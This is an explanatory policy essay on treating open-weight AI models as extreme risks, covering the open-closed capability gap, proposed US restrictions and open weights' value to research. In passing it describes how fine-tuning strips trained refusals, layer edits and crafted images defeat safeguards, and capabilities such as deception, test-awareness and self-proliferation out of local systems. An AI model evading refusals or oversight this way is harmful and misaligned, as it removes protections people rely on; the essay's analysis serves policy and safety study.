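# Treating open-weight AI as an extreme risk: what it would cost open research and how regulators could tell open from closed releases

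## What is an open-weight model, and what does it mean to call one an extreme risk?

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose weights, the numbers it learned in training, anyone can download. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model on their own machines, study it and change it, without an account or the developer's knowledge. The best-known AI systems, such as ChatGPT and Claude, are closed, which means that the developer keeps the weights and users reach the model through an app or a paid interface. Governments have worried about the difference for some years. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes in an overview of the debate that the US government sought views on models with "widely available" weights through an executive order in October 2023. The question has become more pressing since then, because the best open-weight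 models, most of them now Chinese, are only months behind the best closed ones.

### Weights, training and fine-tuning

A language model is a very long calculation. It takes in text as numbers, multiplies and adds these with billions of stored numbers called weights, and outputs a probability for every word or word fragment that might come next. The weights start out random, so the output is random at first. During training, a program feeds the model real text, compares its probabilities with the word that actually follows, and adjusts the weights slightly to make that word more likely. After trillions of words, the weights hold whatever the model has learned about grammar, chemistry or programming, and there is no separate file of facts or rules.

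Developers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. The total is called training compute, and several laws use it as a threshold. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI models, estimates that Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model released by the Chinese company Moonshot in January 2026, took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Its estimate for GPT-5, a closed model that OpenAI released in August 2025, is roughly ten times higher, though Epoch marks that figure as speculative. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review that over 100 experts helped to prepare.

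Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model, usually on far less data, to fit it to a purpose such as legal drafting or a language with few speakers. This is why free weights are so valuable to people who could never pay for the original training. Developers also use fine-tuning to teach a model to decline harmful requests, so the refusals are stored in the same weights as everything else the model has learned. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. This requires the other model's answers but not its weights, so a closed model can be the source.

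### From closed to fully open

Bengio and colleagues set out a range from secrecy to full publication, with several steps between. Some models never leave their developer. Others are available only through an app or an interface that lets programmers send requests from their own software, and a few developers let customers fine-tune a version that stays on the company's servers. All of these count as closed, including Anthropic's Claude. Moonshot's Kimi K3, which Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) covered at its launch in July, is an open-weight model. A fully open model, such as Olmo 3 from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, also comes with its training data and training code.

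Journalists and companies often call all downloadable models "open source". CSET and Bengio and colleagues both object to this, since many of these models come with restrictive licences or without the code and data that produced them. Meta's Llama models are the usual example. The distinction matters in practice because a researcher who wants to know why a model gives a certain answer may need the training data, which the weights don't include. Structured access is a middle option in which a developer gives chosen researchers deeper access to a closed model without publishing anything.

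### What a developer gives up by publishing

Releasing a model's weights is irreversible. A site that hosts open models, such as Hugging Face, can delete its copy, and Bengio and colleagues think this is a real barrier for many casual users, but copies on private drives and other sites remain. The developer also can't fix a flaw for everyone. When a company updates a closed model on its servers, all its users get the fix, whereas each user of an open-weight model decides whether to install the update.

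The same permanence is a large part of the appeal, because nobody can withdraw a model that customers already hold. In June 2026, according to Dawn's *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge*, the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to block non-Americans from its most powerful models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and the company took both offline altogether because of the complexity of screening its users.

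The other loss concerns safeguards, the measures that stop a model from giving harmful help. Some, such as filters on requests and answers, account monitoring and bans for abusers, run on the developer's servers and don't apply to a downloaded copy of the model. Trained refusals are part of the downloaded model, but anyone who has the weights can remove them with further training. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, says in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) that refusal training is often easy to reverse. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, goes further in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, calling the safeguards on such models "effectively meaningless".

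That is probably too strong. Bengio and colleagues point out that many users have neither the skill nor the motive to remove safeguards, and they worry about the determined few who do. Knowledge that a model never learned is also harder to extract than knowledge it was trained to withhold. They cite research in which removing harmful material from the training data resisted hostile fine-tuning ten times better than defences added afterwards, though it may also weaken useful abilities somewhat. Closed weights can also be stolen if the developer's security fails, and the thief would then have exactly what someone who downloads open weights has. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of this.

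### What counts as extreme

A model that cannot do much harm stays fairly harmless when its refusals are removed, so the danger of a release depends on what the model can do. The usual vocabulary for discussing that danger comes from *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), written by 21 researchers, more than half of them at Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic. The paper calls a risk extreme if the harm would be extremely large in scale, "even relative to the scale of deployment". Its yardsticks are tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars of economic or environmental damage, or severe disruption of the social and political order, such as a war between states.

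This definition is partly vague. One can count deaths and financial losses, but the list of disruptions also includes "a significant erosion in the quality of public discourse", which many people would argue social media caused years ago. In practice, the debate over open weights centres on pandemics, crippling cyberattacks and loss of human control over AI systems.

Shevlane and colleagues trace such harm to two sources. In misuse, a person turns the model to a harmful end. In misalignment, the model applies its abilities harmfully though nobody asked it to. They leave out harm from plain incompetence, and harm that depends mostly on wider social and economic forces, because tests of a model shed less light on those forces and existing tests already cover incompetence. Then they list nine dangerous capabilities:

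- cyber-offence
- deception
- persuasion and manipulation
- political strategy
- acquiring or building weapons
- planning over long periods
- developing other AI systems
- situational awareness, which includes telling a test from real use
- self-proliferation, which includes escaping the local computer system and running copies elsewhere

They expect the riskiest cases to combine several of these. Their rule of thumb is to treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming misuse or misalignment. To deploy such a model, a developer would need very strong controls against misuse and very strong assurance that the model will behave as intended.

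This rule covers both closed and open models. A developer that publishes a model's weights largely gives up its controls against misuse, so the judgement about an open release depends on what the model can do without its safeguards.

Most of the harm that people now do with AI falls far below this bar. Bengio and colleagues list scams, fraud, blackmail and intimate images made without consent. Such cases are well documented, though systematic figures on how common they are remain scarce. Open-weight models play a part in them, and the victims' losses are real, but each case typically hurts a person or a firm rather than a population. The evidence for extreme risks, by contrast, consists mostly of tests and inference about events that have not happened. An argument that moves from fake nude images to pandemics therefore switches from one kind of risk to another. Replying that today's models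 have killed nobody also fails to address a claim about next year's models.

Calling an open-weight model an extreme risk means claiming that it could give people the ability to cause harm on this scale, and that publishing it makes more harm possible than existing models, tools and information already allow. Researchers call this added harm the marginal risk. Uplift is the measured gain in a person's ability to do a harmful task with a model's help. The claim has to be about particular models. Even the Centre for the Governance of AI, in a 2023 warning that CSET quotes, referred only to "some highly capable foundation models" that were likely to come soon, and it granted that open-sourcing had brought large net benefits for most software.

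### How far open models trail closed ones

If the most capable closed models approach the threshold first, AISI treats the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders with access to the best closed systems to prepare, before similar abilities may circulate without the same safeguards. Estimates of how long the lag lasts differ.

In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that the gap had averaged four months since January, on an index that combines scores from many benchmarks (standard tests) into one scale of general ability. The gap was 8 points on that index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The scores are uncertain. Epoch's interval for Kimi K2.6, the April 2026 successor to K2.5, runs from 148 to 159, which is wider than the 8-point gap.

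AISI's July 2026 estimate covers only cyber tasks and two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI gave models 70 short problems, with five attempts at each, and also tested them in simulated networks. One of these tests is a 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models of four months earlier on the short problems, and got as far in the company network as a closed model released almost seven months before it. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse in that network. AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so the trend was towards a smaller gap. However, the simulated networks have no active defenders, and AISI treats the results from them as weaker evidence.

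Newer estimates put open-weight models somewhat further behind the frontier, meaning the most capable models of the day. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, gives a lag of 6 to 7 months on cyber tasks for GLM-5.3 in October 2026. An earlier evaluation by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about 8 months behind.

| Source | Date | What the tests covered | Lag |
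|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General ability | about 3 months |
| CAISI | April 2026 | General ability, DeepSeek V4 Pro | about 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber tasks, two Chinese models | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Visual reasoning about furniture assembly | about 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cyber tasks, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

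The last row is not good evidence of a widening gap, because Epoch and AISI use different tests. Epoch's cyber index combines about fifteen benchmarks, which mostly test skill at building exploits (working attacks on a software flaw), according to its analysis *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* AISI uses its own tasks.

What all these numbers have in common is the way they look backwards. The blogger yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, writes the sum out:

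lag = D − T

The lag is D − T, where D is the release date of an open model with score S and T is the earliest date on which any closed model had scored S or more. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the index he used, a level GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier, so the lag was 3.4 months. The best closed model at the time, Claude Fable 5, scored 60.

Open models can therefore stay only a short time behind closed ones while the gap in ability grows. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen. GLM-5.2 still matched models from before the jump, but AISI warns that this result does not predict whether open models will make a similar one. Kimi K3's standing depends on the test. In July it beat Fable 5 at front-end coding in a ranking that Axios reported. On offensive cyber tasks it was far behind the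 leading US models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, though CAISI cautions that its own cyber score for Kimi K3 comes from a single benchmark of 41 tasks.

Public benchmarks may also make open models look closer to closed ones than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison on the forum LessWrong, found that the gap was almost twice as large on private tests as on public ones, though faulty hosting by third parties may make it look larger than it is. Measuring the gap in months also leaves out cost. AISI put the cost of one long attack run at about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

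The lag also lasts only as long as a handful of companies keep publishing. China's leadership praises openness but also demands "security and controllability", and Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the leadership has not yet decided how to balance the two.

### The dispute

Supporters of restrictions want different measures for different reasons. The Centre for the Governance of AI feared catastrophic misuse of future models. The White House favours banning particular Chinese models on national security grounds, according to a New York Times report summarised in The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*. Anthropic and OpenAI are reportedly also lobbying in private against Chinese open models, whose low prices hurt both companies. In public, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejects a ban but asks for mandatory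 safety testing, chip controls and action against distillation, as Hindustan Times' *Don’t close the doors on open-weight AI* reports. Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft and the other signatories of a July 2026 letter oppose restrictions. The letter had 25 signatories at first, by the count of The News International's *Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft defend open-weight AI against proposed US bans*, and later nearly 150, including OpenAI. They concede "real and distinct risks" but fear that restrictions would stifle competition, drive innovation abroad and leave defenders with weaker tools than attackers. Many of them also have business interests in open models. Other critics, whose views CSET records from 2023, worried about concentrated power. The AI researcher Andrew Ng suspected large companies of using talk of danger to win licensing rules against open rivals. Yann LeCun, another prominent researcher, thought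 that having people get their information through a few proprietary systems was a greater danger than any catastrophe from open ones.

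## What would the proposed restrictions require of someone who publishes weights?

Most of the proposals attach duties to any sufficiently dangerous model, open or closed, and few would ban open weights as such. But several of these duties depend on the developer still holding the only copy. A company with a closed model can meet them by paying for tests, guards and lawyers, while someone who wants to publish weights may be able to comply only by not publishing them.

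NTIA, the US Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecoms and internet policy, lists several possible restrictions. The government could prohibit wide distribution of weights, control their export, license the firms that receive them, or require a staged release, in which the developer widens access step by step. Gladstone AI, a firm that wrote an action plan for the US State Department in 2024, urged the government to consider outlawing the publication of powerful models' weights, with prison as a possible penalty. No such law followed, and none of the bills discussed below has become law, but their wording is still the best guide to what a restriction would involve.

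### A licence before training or release

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) set out the case for licences in *Frontier AI Regulation*, whose contributors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They discuss requiring a government licence to deploy a frontier model widely, much as a drug company needs approval before selling a drug, and possibly another licence to develop one. To get a development licence, a company might have to protect its weights against theft and assess the risks before training starts. The paper cites experimental aircraft and dangerous pathogens as precedents, since both need permission at the research stage. Anderljung and colleagues would reserve licences for the highest-risk work, and thought that imposing them on the models of 2023 could be an excessive burden.

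They call open release "an important public good" but suggest holding back dangerous capabilities "until safe deployment is demonstrably feasible". They compare this to the way security researchers keep a software flaw secret until the company concerned has had time to fix it.

Their plan for what happens after the risk assessment would be harder on open releases than that remark suggests. It has four outcomes:

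- If the model almost certainly poses no severe risk, the developer can release it without further restrictions.
- If the tests are inconclusive, the developer restricts transfers of the weights to high-risk parties and watches for new dangers, for perhaps 12 months.
- If some uses are dangerous, the developer adds guardrails such as identity checks on users, limits on fine-tuning and close monitoring.
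- If nobody can reduce the severe risks with enough confidence, the developer does not deploy the model and considers deleting it.

A closed model can reach customers in the first three cases, but an open one can be released immediately only in the first, because a public download has no identity checks or limits on fine-tuning. The 12-month wait would also hurt an open release more, because a closed developer could sell access during that time. Most estimates put open models three to eight months behind closed ones, so an open model held back for a year would probably be out of date when released.

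The first recommendation in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) is to accept that some models "will be too risky to open-source, at least initially". Seger and colleagues did not claim that any existing model was too risky, and they expected some models to become safe to publish later, as defences improve. Before publishing, a developer would have to let red-teamers (testers who play the attacker) fine-tune the model to test what other people could turn it into. This stricter test seems fair to me in principle, because customers of a closed model can't strip out its safeguards in the same way. It is also open-ended because, as Seger and colleagues admit, it is difficult to anticipate how strangers will fine-tune a model.

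One proposed compromise is the gated download, in which the developer checks who is asking for the weights, keeps records and, where feasible, puts a unique fingerprint in each copy. The best-known precedent dates from February 2023, when Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them. Anderljung and colleagues report that users had posted the files on several websites within a week.

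Milder versions of the licence exist. NTIA recommended that the federal government set criteria for which models need testing before their weights become widely available, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of release that depend on demonstrated safety. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledge the main objections to a full licensing regime, which are that it could concentrate power in licensed companies and that those companies could capture the regulator. They suggest subsidies to help small developers comply. A subsidy would pay for the tests, but it wouldn't help a developer whose licence required monitoring every user.

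### The ability to shut a model down

California's SB 1047 came closer to becoming law than any other proposal. It would have required developers to "implement the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown" before starting to train a covered model, according to the text reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024).

A full shutdown meant stopping the training, the model "controlled by a developer" and all derivatives that the developer controlled. It did not cover copies on other people's machines, so a laboratory that had published its weights could comply by switching off its own servers. The duty is therefore easy for open developers to meet, but almost useless against a dangerous model that is already in circulation.

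Anderljung and colleagues go further and say developers should have "the legal and technical ability to quickly roll back deployed models". They give "not open-sourcing models until doing so appears sufficiently safe" as an example of how to keep that ability. They also want a light risk assessment about every three months, with updated guardrails if the risk has grown. An open developer could repeat the assessment but could not impose the updated guardrails on people who already have the weights.

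The lawmakers also narrowed which models the bill covered. An early version applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. Under the final text, a newly trained model counted only if that computing power also cost more than $100 million. A model made by fine-tuning a covered one counted if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and cost more than $10 million. An early draft, as summarised by the legislative database LegiPlex, also required developers to decide whether they could "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability, which is hard to judge before a model exists. The final text required reasonable care instead.

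These thresholds would have exempted almost everyone who publishes weights, including some who publish very capable models. Epoch AI estimates that the training run for Kimi K2.5, one of the best open-weight models of early 2026, was about a seventeenth of the threshold. The bill would not have covered that model before 2027, when a state agency could have started changing the threshold.

The bill also required companies that rent out large computing clusters to identify any customer buying enough computing power to train a covered model, and to be able to shut down that customer's machines. The cluster company would therefore have been able to stop an open developer's training run on rented hardware, but not to disable copies of the model that other people had downloaded to their own computers.

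### Liability for what others do with copies

The bill's harder requirement for open developers was to take reasonable care that neither a covered model nor its derivatives would cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. A developer could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. These provisions covered unmodified copies, copies combined with other software and some fine-tuned copies, including those outside the developer's control.

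Under the fine-tuning amendments, anyone who spent more than $10 million and used enough computing power to fine-tune a model became the developer of a new covered model and took on the duties for it. Below that threshold, the original developer was meant to remain responsible. Read literally, though, the definition includes a lightly fine-tuned copy only if the work cost over $10 million, which leaves out the cheap fine-tuning that removes refusals. I suspect this is a drafting error, because the developer's safety protocol had to address all later modifications, including the removal of safeguards.

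After release, a closed developer can still show reasonable care by watching for abuse, banning accounts and tightening its filters, but an open developer can show it only beforehand. CSET notes that oversight of a released open model depends on users being open about how they use it, and criminals won't be. Seger and colleagues list ways a developer could demonstrate due care under ordinary negligence law, and one is keeping the ability to limit harm after release, which a publisher of weights gives up.

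Two other clauses in SB 1047 could have hurt open developers in court. When judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court could compare its safety protocol with those of "developers of comparably powerful models". Most of those developers would be closed, with protections that an open release can't have. The bill also voided contract terms that shifted liability to users in return for access, so the disclaimer of responsibility that usually comes with free software would have given developers little protection.

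However, the bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, and harm to which the model had made no material contribution. These exclusions are close to a legal version of marginal risk, and they would have protected most open releases. The standard was reasonable care, so a developer was not automatically liable when someone misused a copy. For violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the state could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the training compute, and up to 30% for later violations. For a model just over the $100 million line, the maximum penalties would be about $10 million and $30 million, plus damages.

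Meta, then the largest American publisher of open weights, objected in a letter that the bill would "jeopardize open-source models relied on by startups and small businesses" (quoted in European Audiovisual Observatory, 2024). Nearly all of the startups would have been below the thresholds, but they stood to lose if Meta, facing liability for copies it couldn't monitor, stopped giving its models away. That risk was real, though its size depended on Meta's own decision, and Meta had an interest in making it sound large.

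Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) reports that he was concerned about which models it covered.

Liability has further weaknesses as a remedy for extreme risk. Seger and colleagues point out that it is hard to prove who caused a harm when a criminal misused the developer's model, and that courts can act only after the model's release. They want liability to complement regulation, because only regulation can be enforced before release.

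### Export licences for weights

The ENFORCE Act (*Enhancing National Frameworks for Overseas Restriction of Critical Exports Act*, 2024) would have let the president require Americans to get a Commerce Department licence to export a covered AI system. Its definition of an AI system covered software and hardware, "including artificial intelligence model weights and any numerical parameters" that go with them.

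A system was covered if it "exhibits, or could foreseeably be modified to exhibit," capabilities that seriously threaten national security. The definition's examples were help with weapons of mass destruction, automated cyberattacks and evasion of human control. Such a system was covered "even if it is provided to end users with technical safeguards". That wording suits open-weight models, whose safeguards users can remove, but it applied equally to closed models. The Commerce Department had a year to replace this interim definition with its own.

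The sponsors had sales in mind, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *ENFORCE Act Bill Summary* (2024) warns that a leading American company could sell its most powerful system to China without even applying for a licence. A seller can name the buyer and destination on an application, but someone who publishes weights can't, because the download is open to anyone. A licence to publish weights would in effect be a licence to export them to every country, including China, which is the transfer the sponsors wanted to stop. The bill doesn't specify whether posting a file on a public website is an export, but a publisher would find it difficult to rely on that omission, since the licensing power also reached transfers within a country and activities that support the development or use of a covered system.

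SIIA (2024), a software industry trade association, argued that licences suit AI badly because models are "constantly learning and adapting" and engineers keep fine-tuning them. The first point is wrong for open weights, since a published file doesn't change after release. The fine-tuning point is more serious, because anyone can modify a covered model and each modified version might need its own licence. SIIA also noted that the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence had recommended export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, not on models.

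The House committee approved the bill by 43 votes to 3 on 22 May 2024, two weeks after its introduction. LegiScan's *US HB8315* (2024) lists no later action.

### Bans on using or importing Chinese models

Senator Josh Hawley's bill of January 2025, the *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025*, went much further than a licence. It would prohibit the import of AI technology or intellectual property "developed or produced in the People's Republic of China", and the export of American AI technology to China. The import and export bans do not mention weights, but the bill's definition is broad enough to cover them, since it includes any technology or intellectual property that "could be used to contribute to" AI capabilities.

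Senator Hawley introduced the bill shortly after the Chinese company DeepSeek alarmed American investors with a cheap and capable model. TechInformed (2025) reported that the bill would ban Americans from downloading models such as DeepSeek R1, with penalties of up to 20 years in prison and fines of up to $1 million for individuals and $100 million for companies. Hawley's office says in *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China* that the bill would also ban American companies from doing AI research in China or with Chinese companies.

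This rule would ban models based on their origin, regardless of how dangerous they are. A small Chinese translation model would be as illegal as one that could help build a weapon. The closed version of a Chinese model would also be banned, but a company can switch online services fairly quickly, whereas a product or thesis built on particular weights would have to be redone. The export clause also has no exception for free publication, so an American who posted weights on a website accessible in China might break it.

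Gupta and Reddie (2025), in *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation*, argued that the bill could damage the American lead it was meant to protect. In June 2026, wtfvote.us, a site that tracks legislation, still listed the bill as being with the Senate Judiciary Committee.

### What officials were weighing in July 2026

The release of Kimi K3 revived the idea of acting against Chinese models. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, the Trump administration considered several steps against open models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories that it accused of stealing American research through distillation. The New York Times report on selective bans, mentioned earlier, is consistent with this. Sanctions would apply to the laboratory rather than to a particular file, and their wording would determine whether Americans could still download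 and adapt the laboratory's free weights.

The White House's official policy, however, was to encourage open weights. Its AI Action Plan calls them "essential for academic research", according to the text reproduced by Interconnects, an AI newsletter. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said that this policy had not changed despite rumours of an executive order, according to a summary by the software vendor MindStudio. A government can support open models in general and still punish some of the companies that make them.

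Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes Interconnects and argues strongly for open models, was more pessimistic. In *6 months to live for open models*, published on 12 July, Lambert (2026) predicted that within six months, or by January 2027, the government would "ban or indefinitely delay" any open-weight model well above the level of GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or GLM-5.2.

Lambert starts from the fairly steady gap between open and closed models. If the gap holds, he thinks an open model will soon match Anthropic's Mythos, a new White House system for checking models will flag it, and the habit of blocking such models will be hard to undo. He expects the government to claim the right to review models above some level of capability, and to raise that level more slowly for open models than for closed ones, partly because closed models are easier to secure and their makers lobby better. As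 evidence, he cites a meeting on 9 June at which Reflection AI, an American company that plans to release open models, asked for exemptions from the government's framework.

Lambert's forecast is informed guesswork. He admits there was no official information about the rumoured order, and he thought it would probably affect only Chinese models and government use. But he is right that review would work differently on an open release. As he describes it, the rollout of the closed model GPT-5.6 limited its benefits to a few companies. Developers of open weights can't limit a release this way unless they keep the model closed for a time.

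### Would a national ban stop bad actors?

Lambert's main objection to a ban in one country is that American researchers and companies would obey it and go without, while criminals could still very easily get any model that remained legal in China. Amodei agrees, and Axios quotes him as saying that "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses", although Lambert accuses Amodei's company of campaigning for what amounts to a ban on Chinese models.

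I think the argument mostly holds against a ban on importing or using a model. A university would consult its lawyers and stop using the model. Someone planning to attack a hospital network already risks prison, so making it a further offence to possess a banned model would do little to deter them.

But it goes too far in treating access as all or nothing. The largest open models have over a trillion weights, and few criminals own the hardware to run them, so many would rent machines or use a company that hosts the model. A ban on American hosts would close the most convenient routes, and a host abroad might be slower, more expensive or less reliable. That could put off unskilled and impatient users, though we can only guess how many there are. It would barely hinder a foreign intelligence service.

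A ban on publishing weights restricts supply, so its effect depends on who else is publishing. An American ban would stop people in every country from downloading American models, which would achieve something if those models were clearly the best available. With Chinese laboratories in the lead, it would leave the strongest open models available. Lambert wants American companies to release open models at the frontier as soon as they can. If they succeed, his argument against a ban on American releases will weaken, because the ban would then remove something bad actors couldn't get elsewhere.

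The effect of American restrictions also depends on China. Lambert says only a global agreement could cap open models, and he considers one far off. As Webster argues, Beijing has not settled its own policy. If it restricted Chinese labs for its own reasons, American restrictions would have a much greater effect.

Some bans aren't aimed at criminals. A government that keeps Chinese models out of its own offices may fear hidden flaws or dependence on a rival, so it intends to bind law-abiding users. Sanctions over distillation are meant to punish a company. The argument about bad actors is a good answer to someone who defends an import ban as protection against pandemics or cyberattacks, but it doesn't apply to these other measures, which need their own justification.

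Lambert adds that closed models leak too. Outsiders got into Mythos while it was still in a small private test. This is a fair reason to demand better security from closed developers, but a company can cut off an intruder once it notices one.

### Three publishers

The table shows how the duties would add up for three hypothetical American publishers. A doctoral student fine-tunes a small Chinese model for a few hundred dollars and posts the result. A non-profit laboratory trains a mid-sized model from scratch and publishes its weights, data and code. A company spends more than $100 million on a near-frontier model, finds in testing that some uses would be dangerous without safeguards, and still wants to publish it. The table assumes that every duty applies to all three, regardless of the thresholds in the texts. The verdicts are my own reading of the wording.

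| Duty | Doctoral student | Non-profit laboratory | Company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence to release (Anderljung and colleagues) | Only at a cost: the tests could cost more than the project | Only at a cost: outside testers and delay | Not at all, unless it first removes the dangerous abilities |
| Shut down its own copies (SB 1047) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Roll back every copy (Anderljung and colleagues) | Not at all | Not at all | Not at all |
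| Reasonable care over modified copies (SB 1047) | Yes: a small model leaves little to guard against | Only at a cost: tests with hostile fine-tuning, legal advice | Only at a cost: the same on a larger scale, with a real chance of losing in court |
| Export licence (ENFORCE Act) | Not at all, unless the licence covers every country | Not at all, unless the licence covers every country | Not at all, unless the licence covers every country |
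| No Chinese models (Hawley's bill) | Only at a cost: start again from another model | Yes | Yes |

Once the thresholds are taken into account, few of the proposals would cover the student or the non-profit laboratory. Anderljung and colleagues want licences only for the most dangerous work, SB 1047 started at $100 million in training costs, and the ENFORCE Act required a serious threat to national security. Only Hawley's bill would still cover the student, and of these proposals it has the least to do with extreme risk.

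That leaves the company, which can't meet the requirements in three of the rows however much it spends. The student also depends on companies like it. Under SB 1047, someone who cheaply fine-tuned a large open model had no duties, because the drafters left those with the firm that had trained it. This spared small users, but it gave the firm a good reason not to publish the model they needed.

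## What does research use open weights for, and what would it lose without them?

Researchers need a model's weights to look inside the model, change it, or run the same version years later. A chat window or programming interface is enough for a great deal of other research, which only requires sending questions and studying the answers. Most scientists who do use weights work with small or old models, which a rule for the most capable models would not affect. Such a rule would mainly hinder studies of strong models, including studies of their dangers.

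### Work that needs the weights

*The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025) sorts 258 papers from 2019 to 2024 by how they used a model's weights. Some of this work examines how models function. A language model consists of layers, each passing its results to the next. Researchers in Singapore found several layers that mattered most to safety in two open models, Llama-2 and Mistral, and edited them. The edited models resisted jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a refusal, and still did well on harmless questions.

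Other researchers change a model's training to see what difference it makes. A team from the University of Virginia and Princeton devised a simpler reward function, the formula that scores a model's answers during some kinds of training. When they fine-tuned two open models with it, it worked better than the methods they compared it with and used less computing power. They could not have done this through a closed model's interface, which doesn't let customers use their own training method. Researchers can't answer every question about causes with weights alone, though, and none of the eight model families that Miller and colleagues looked at came with its training data.

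Many tests of safeguards need the weights because the tester has to play the part of someone who has them. In one study, researchers altered single layers of a network and found that even a minor edit to a particular layer could lead to unacceptable answers about biotechnology and finance. Another team used its knowledge of a model's internals to craft images that controlled the output more than 80% of the time. These results are also part of the case for restricting open weights, since they show that someone who has the weights can get past a model's safeguards. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) acknowledge both that open weights allow more open research and testing and that the freedom to modify them makes their risks harder to manage.

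Another team can rerun an experiment on an open-weight model years later because the published file doesn't change, whereas a company can change or withdraw a closed model. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance* (2025) reports that of 69 software-engineering studies that used OpenAI's services, only five were fit for reproduction. One study had used three models, only one of which was still available. The researchers were partly to blame, since some had not recorded exactly which version they used, but even careful records don't make a rerun possible once the company has retired the model.

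Open weights also let people adapt a model to needs that its developer neglected. Researchers trained GPT-2 further on a large amount of Spanish text, and Llama-2 on Chinese instructions, because language models were weak in both languages. A team working on a language with few speakers could use the same method, and would have less reason to expect a company to do the work. SkinGPT-4, an experimental system for diagnosing skin diseases, combines an open language model with a vision model and was trained on images and doctors' notes. A hospital with open weights can do such training on its own machines, which Miller and colleagues consider an advantage because privacy concerns may prevent it from sending its records to a company.

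### Which conclusions a closed model can support

Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* that who holds a model's weights often matters even for the many studies that only put questions to the model. Without taking measurements of their own, they asked what a researcher has to assume before drawing a general conclusion from a model's answers, and whether someone who uses a closed model can check those assumptions.

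One assumption researchers make is that the model they study stays the same. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4's scores on a test of recognising prime numbers varied by up to 60% between the March and June 2023 versions. Neither of those GPT-3.5 versions is still available. Michaelov and colleagues call this the versioning problem.

A researcher who tests a commercial product also has to assume that its answers come from the model. The product may add hidden instructions, filters, web search or a calculator, and the user can't separate their effects from the model's. If the product does well at arithmetic, for example, the reason may be the calculator. The paper calls this the credit assignment problem.

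Finally, a closed model usually returns only text. Suppose a model has to predict what a camper who forgot her pillow would stuff into an old sweater. A model with some grasp of the physical world should give "leaves" a higher probability than "water", even if its first choice is another word. Someone with the weights can look up both probabilities, but someone who sees only the first choice cannot. This also matters in medical diagnosis, where a doctor would want to know how confident the model is, because most methods of estimating confidence use these probabilities. Asking the model to state its confidence is a poor substitute, because the stated figure may not match the real one.

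The table gives the conclusions of Michaelov and colleagues in plainer words.

| Aim of the study | Is a closed model enough? | Is an open-weight model enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Show that some system can do a task | Yes | Yes |
| Produce a solution that people can check, such as a proof | Yes | Yes |
| Measure how a model behaves | Only if the version stays fixed | Yes |
| Compare models | Only if the version stays fixed and the effects of added components are known | Yes |
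| Explain behaviour from a model's answers | Only if the provider also gives out more information | Yes |
| Explain behaviour from a model's internal workings | No | Sometimes, though it may take training data or code as well |

Providers could remove some of these obstacles by letting users choose an exact version, keeping it available for a reasonable period, offering the model without its added components and releasing the probabilities. Michaelov and colleagues knew of no company that gave the necessary guarantees about versions. They do accept closed models as the right subject for research on how AI affects the public, because hundreds of millions of people use them.

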